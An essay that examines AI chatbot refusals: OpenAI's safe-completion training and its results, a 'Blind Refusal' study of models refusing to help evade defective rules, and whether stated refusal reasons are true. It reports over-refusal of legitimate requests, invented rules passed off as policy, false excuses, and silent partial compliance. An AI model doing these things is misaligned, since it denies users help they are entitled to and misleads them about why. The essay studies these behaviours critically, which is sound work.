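Safe completion is a training method as well as a style. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used it to train GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 learned to judge the request and either comply or refuse, so small differences in phrasing could decide the outcome. In one example, o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

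With safe completion, the model learns to judge its own answer. It first studies examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance without the operational details, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. It then practises on further prompts and receives a reward for each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety measures how well the answer keeps to OpenAI's policy. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, through useful alternatives or a clear and well-reasoned refusal. With invented scores, three answers to the tenant might earn:

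the home address: 1.0 × 0 = 0

"I can't help with that": 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

a reason and help with a letter to the agent: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

A bare refusal earns only slightly more reward than giving out the address. Training with these rewards should push a model toward offering reasons and alternatives, and may be part of why GPT-5 explained its refusals much more often than GPT-4o did.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in one pair differed only in safety training, while those in the other, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, including requests for other people's private information, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

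GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and 10 points when it was malicious. In the controlled pair of models, safe completion improved safety on the unclear prompts and left it about the same on the others, apart from a slight decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The new models' unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

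The controlled model's safe answers to malicious prompts also became more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain is built into the scale, because explaining a refusal raises its score. A bare refusal gets 1 point, a response with safety information gets 2, and one with concrete alternatives gets 3.

Human reviewers, who did not use this scale, also preferred the new style. They compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and three to five reviewers judged each pair.

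| | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers were reading other people's requests, and Yuan and colleagues did not study what users did after a refusal. But their method could affect persistence regardless of how the refusal is worded. If a model judges what it is about to disclose, it would treat a home address the same way however the tenant asks for it, and users may learn that rewording a request doesn't help. A request for something different, such as a business address, would still get a different answer.

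*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, so that the model still declines but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

Safe completion can resemble partial compliance unless the model says what it is leaving out. In the pyrotechnics example, GPT-5 lists the details it won't give, then refers the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. But the method's description of general guidance does not require such a statement, so a model could learn to leave things out silently.

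### Is the stated reason true?

A stated reason can mislead if it is false, or if it is true but had nothing to do with the decision to refuse. Neither is necessarily a lie, since lying requires an intention to deceive and a model may be wrong about why it refused. The tenant is still misinformed, and the developer is the one who can fix that.

The reply "I don't have access to address records" is true if the chatbot has no search tool, but false if it could find the address in seconds. If it is false, the tenant may conclude that the information is unavailable, or waste an evening looking for a chatbot with better tools. A chatbot can avoid accusing the tenant without this white lie, for example by saying "I don't look up home addresses for anyone". The ambiguous "I can't help with that" misleads the tenant if a rule prevents the chatbot from helping but the tenant thinks it lacks the means.

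A model following OpenAI's October 2025 Spec could accurately say, "My guidelines don't allow me to share people's home addresses." It would be inventing a rule if it said the same about a self-employed estate agent's business contact details, because the Spec treated refusing to share those as an error. An invented rule is especially harmful because it makes a mistake look like a policy, and few people bother to argue with a policy. Models may also make this mistake easily. In the training that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model sees the policy while producing the examples but then learns from them without it, so it works from something like memory.

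Users can't always check the rule a refusal cites. OpenAI said in 2025 that its public Model Spec might not include every detail, and a business's instructions to its bot may be confidential.

A moral reason can be true without being the reason the chatbot refused. "Giving out someone's home address without their consent could expose them to harassment" is true whatever the chatbot does, but offering it as an explanation implies that this risk is why the chatbot refused. Changing the facts can test that. Suppose the tenant shows that the landlord prints the address on a public website and invites former tenants to write there. The risk from repeating it is now close to zero. If the chatbot gives the same refusal with the same reason, something other than the risk must be causing the refusal, probably a rule.

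Users see at most a summary of the reasoning that OpenAI's models write before answering. Two examples from Yuan and colleagues show how this reasoning can differ from the refusal. o3's reasoning includes the words "Under policy we must refuse", but the user gets only an apology and a "can't". GPT-5's reasoning mentions both the danger and a category that appears to come from the policy, while its answer mentions only the danger. That answer is not false, because the danger was one of the considerations. But the reward in safe-completion training depends only on the request and the final answer, and it favours refusals that seem well reasoned, whether or not the stated reason is the one that led the model to refuse.

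A refusal that gives a rule's purpose without mentioning the rule can still be honest. A librarian who says that borrowing records are private because readers need to feel free is not lying just because the library also has a written policy. This argument is strong when the rule serves the stated purpose and the speaker would relax it where the purpose doesn't apply. It is weaker for a model that must follow the rule regardless. The 2025 Spec told the assistant to adhere to the Spec "above all else", so a model trained on it that says "I won't, because it would be wrong" may be claiming more independence than it has. Anthropic aims to teach Claude the reasons behind its behaviour, which could make such a sentence more accurate if the training works. In either case, the chatbot can mention both the rule and its purpose: "I follow a rule against sharing home addresses, because it can put people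 at risk."

Partial compliance can mislead even when every sentence is true. If a tenant asks for a landlord's home address and the chatbot replies that people often start with the lease, the advice is sound, but the tenant will assume that the chatbot has tried its best. Anthropic's constitution prohibits leaving something out without saying so, even though users in experiments rated partial compliance above every other kind of refusal. Adding "I've left out the home address" would make the answer honest. Users might then like it less, if they liked these answers partly because they hadn't noticed the refusal. When the missing part is dangerous, the chatbot can say that it has left something out without saying what.

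### When the chatbot defends a bad rule

A stated reason can also be true, and be the actual reason for the refusal, yet still be a poor one. *Blind Refusal*, in which models refused about three quarters of requests for help evading unjust or absurd rules, is about such cases. Its title refers to refusing because a rule exists, regardless of the rule's merits.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar had an AI model write 1,290 requests for practical help in breaking a rule. In most of them, the rule was defective because whoever made it had no authority to do so, its content was unjust or pointless, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rest were controls with just and properly applied rules. Automated checks rejected any supposedly defective rule that a reasonable person could plausibly defend. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, judged models' answers to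 the requests without knowing which model had written them, and its decisions about whether an answer helped closely matched those of two human reviewers.

| Requests | Share that models helped with |
|---|---|
| Evading a just rule | 4.2% |
| Evading a defective rule | 24.6% |
| Evading a defective rule, where helping required no dangerous knowledge | 40.4% |

The models helped about six times as often when the rule was defective. Danger explains some of the refusals, because 57 per cent of the requests about defective rules called for knowledge that could itself do harm, such as knowledge of security systems. But the models also refused most of the harmless requests.

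A model can refuse less often without judging rules better. Grok-4 helped with 58 per cent of the requests about defective rules, more than any other model, but it also helped with a third of the requests about just rules. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with 8 to 11 per cent of the requests about defective rules.

These rates make the models look somewhat less helpful than they were, because the study counted every answer that didn't enable the user to break the rule as a refusal. For example, if a user wanted to evade a housing policy that discriminates against families and the model explained how to file a complaint instead, that counted as a refusal, even though a complaint might serve the user better. The study also gave the models settled facts, whereas a real chatbot gets one side of a dispute and can't verify it, so caution is easier to defend in practice than the study suggests.

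Many refusals discussed the merits of the rule and then declined anyway, though the human reviewers thought that the AI judge found such discussion too often. These refusals are harder to defend. If a chatbot agrees that a housing policy is discriminatory but still declines to help, its argument conflicts with its decision, and the user can reasonably suspect that it hasn't given the real reason. That reason may be a general policy against helping people break rules, or a worry that the user will be evicted, and either would be more useful to hear than sympathy.

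### How much should a refusal explain?

One argument for giving full reasons is that they respect the tenant as someone who can understand the decision and perhaps answer it. They also let the tenant point out mistakes. If the chatbot says that home addresses can expose people to harassment, the tenant can reply that a business address would do. After a bare refusal, the tenant has to guess what went wrong. The chance to correct mistakes matters a lot because models refuse many reasonable requests, including some to get around indefensible rules.

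Defenders of brief refusals can answer that reasons help liars as much as honest users, because liars can learn from each reason which fact to supply next, and a chatbot cannot verify a court case. This objection is strongest when the chatbot decides by judging the user's motives. It is much weaker when the chatbot decides by what it would disclose, because a liar who invents a court case then gets only a business address that anyone could have had.

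Brevity also reduces the lecturing that is common in current models' refusals and tiresome for someone with an innocent purpose. But a refusal's length doesn't determine whether it criticizes the user. "That's an inappropriate thing to ask" is an accusation, while "It could put someone at risk" is the same length and accuses nobody.

The case for saying little is strongest when a user clearly means harm, because explaining exactly which detail makes an answer dangerous could help them. OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, tells the model to disengage politely when someone states an intention to do harm, even if the information requested is general enough to be allowed otherwise. One counterargument is that few people state such intentions, so a rule made for them shouldn't determine how the model refuses everyone else. Naming a harm in general terms also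 reveals little, since a stalker, for example, already knows that a home address can be used for harassment.

Honesty is another reason to keep refusals short, since a refusal without a reason cannot give a false one. As long as developers can't be sure that their models report their reasons accurately, a model that says only "I won't help with that" will mislead fewer people than one that invents a rule or principle. The drawback is that users supply their own explanation, often a worse one, and lose the chance to correct a mistake. Developers could instead test the stated reasons before release by changing one fact at a time in the tenant's request, such as the landlord's consent, and checking whether the refusal changes when its stated reason no longer applies.

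A refusal that passed this test could be short: "I won't give out a private person's home address, because that could put them at risk. If you need to send court papers, I can help you find a business address." The chatbot should offer to find a business address only if it is able and allowed to do so.
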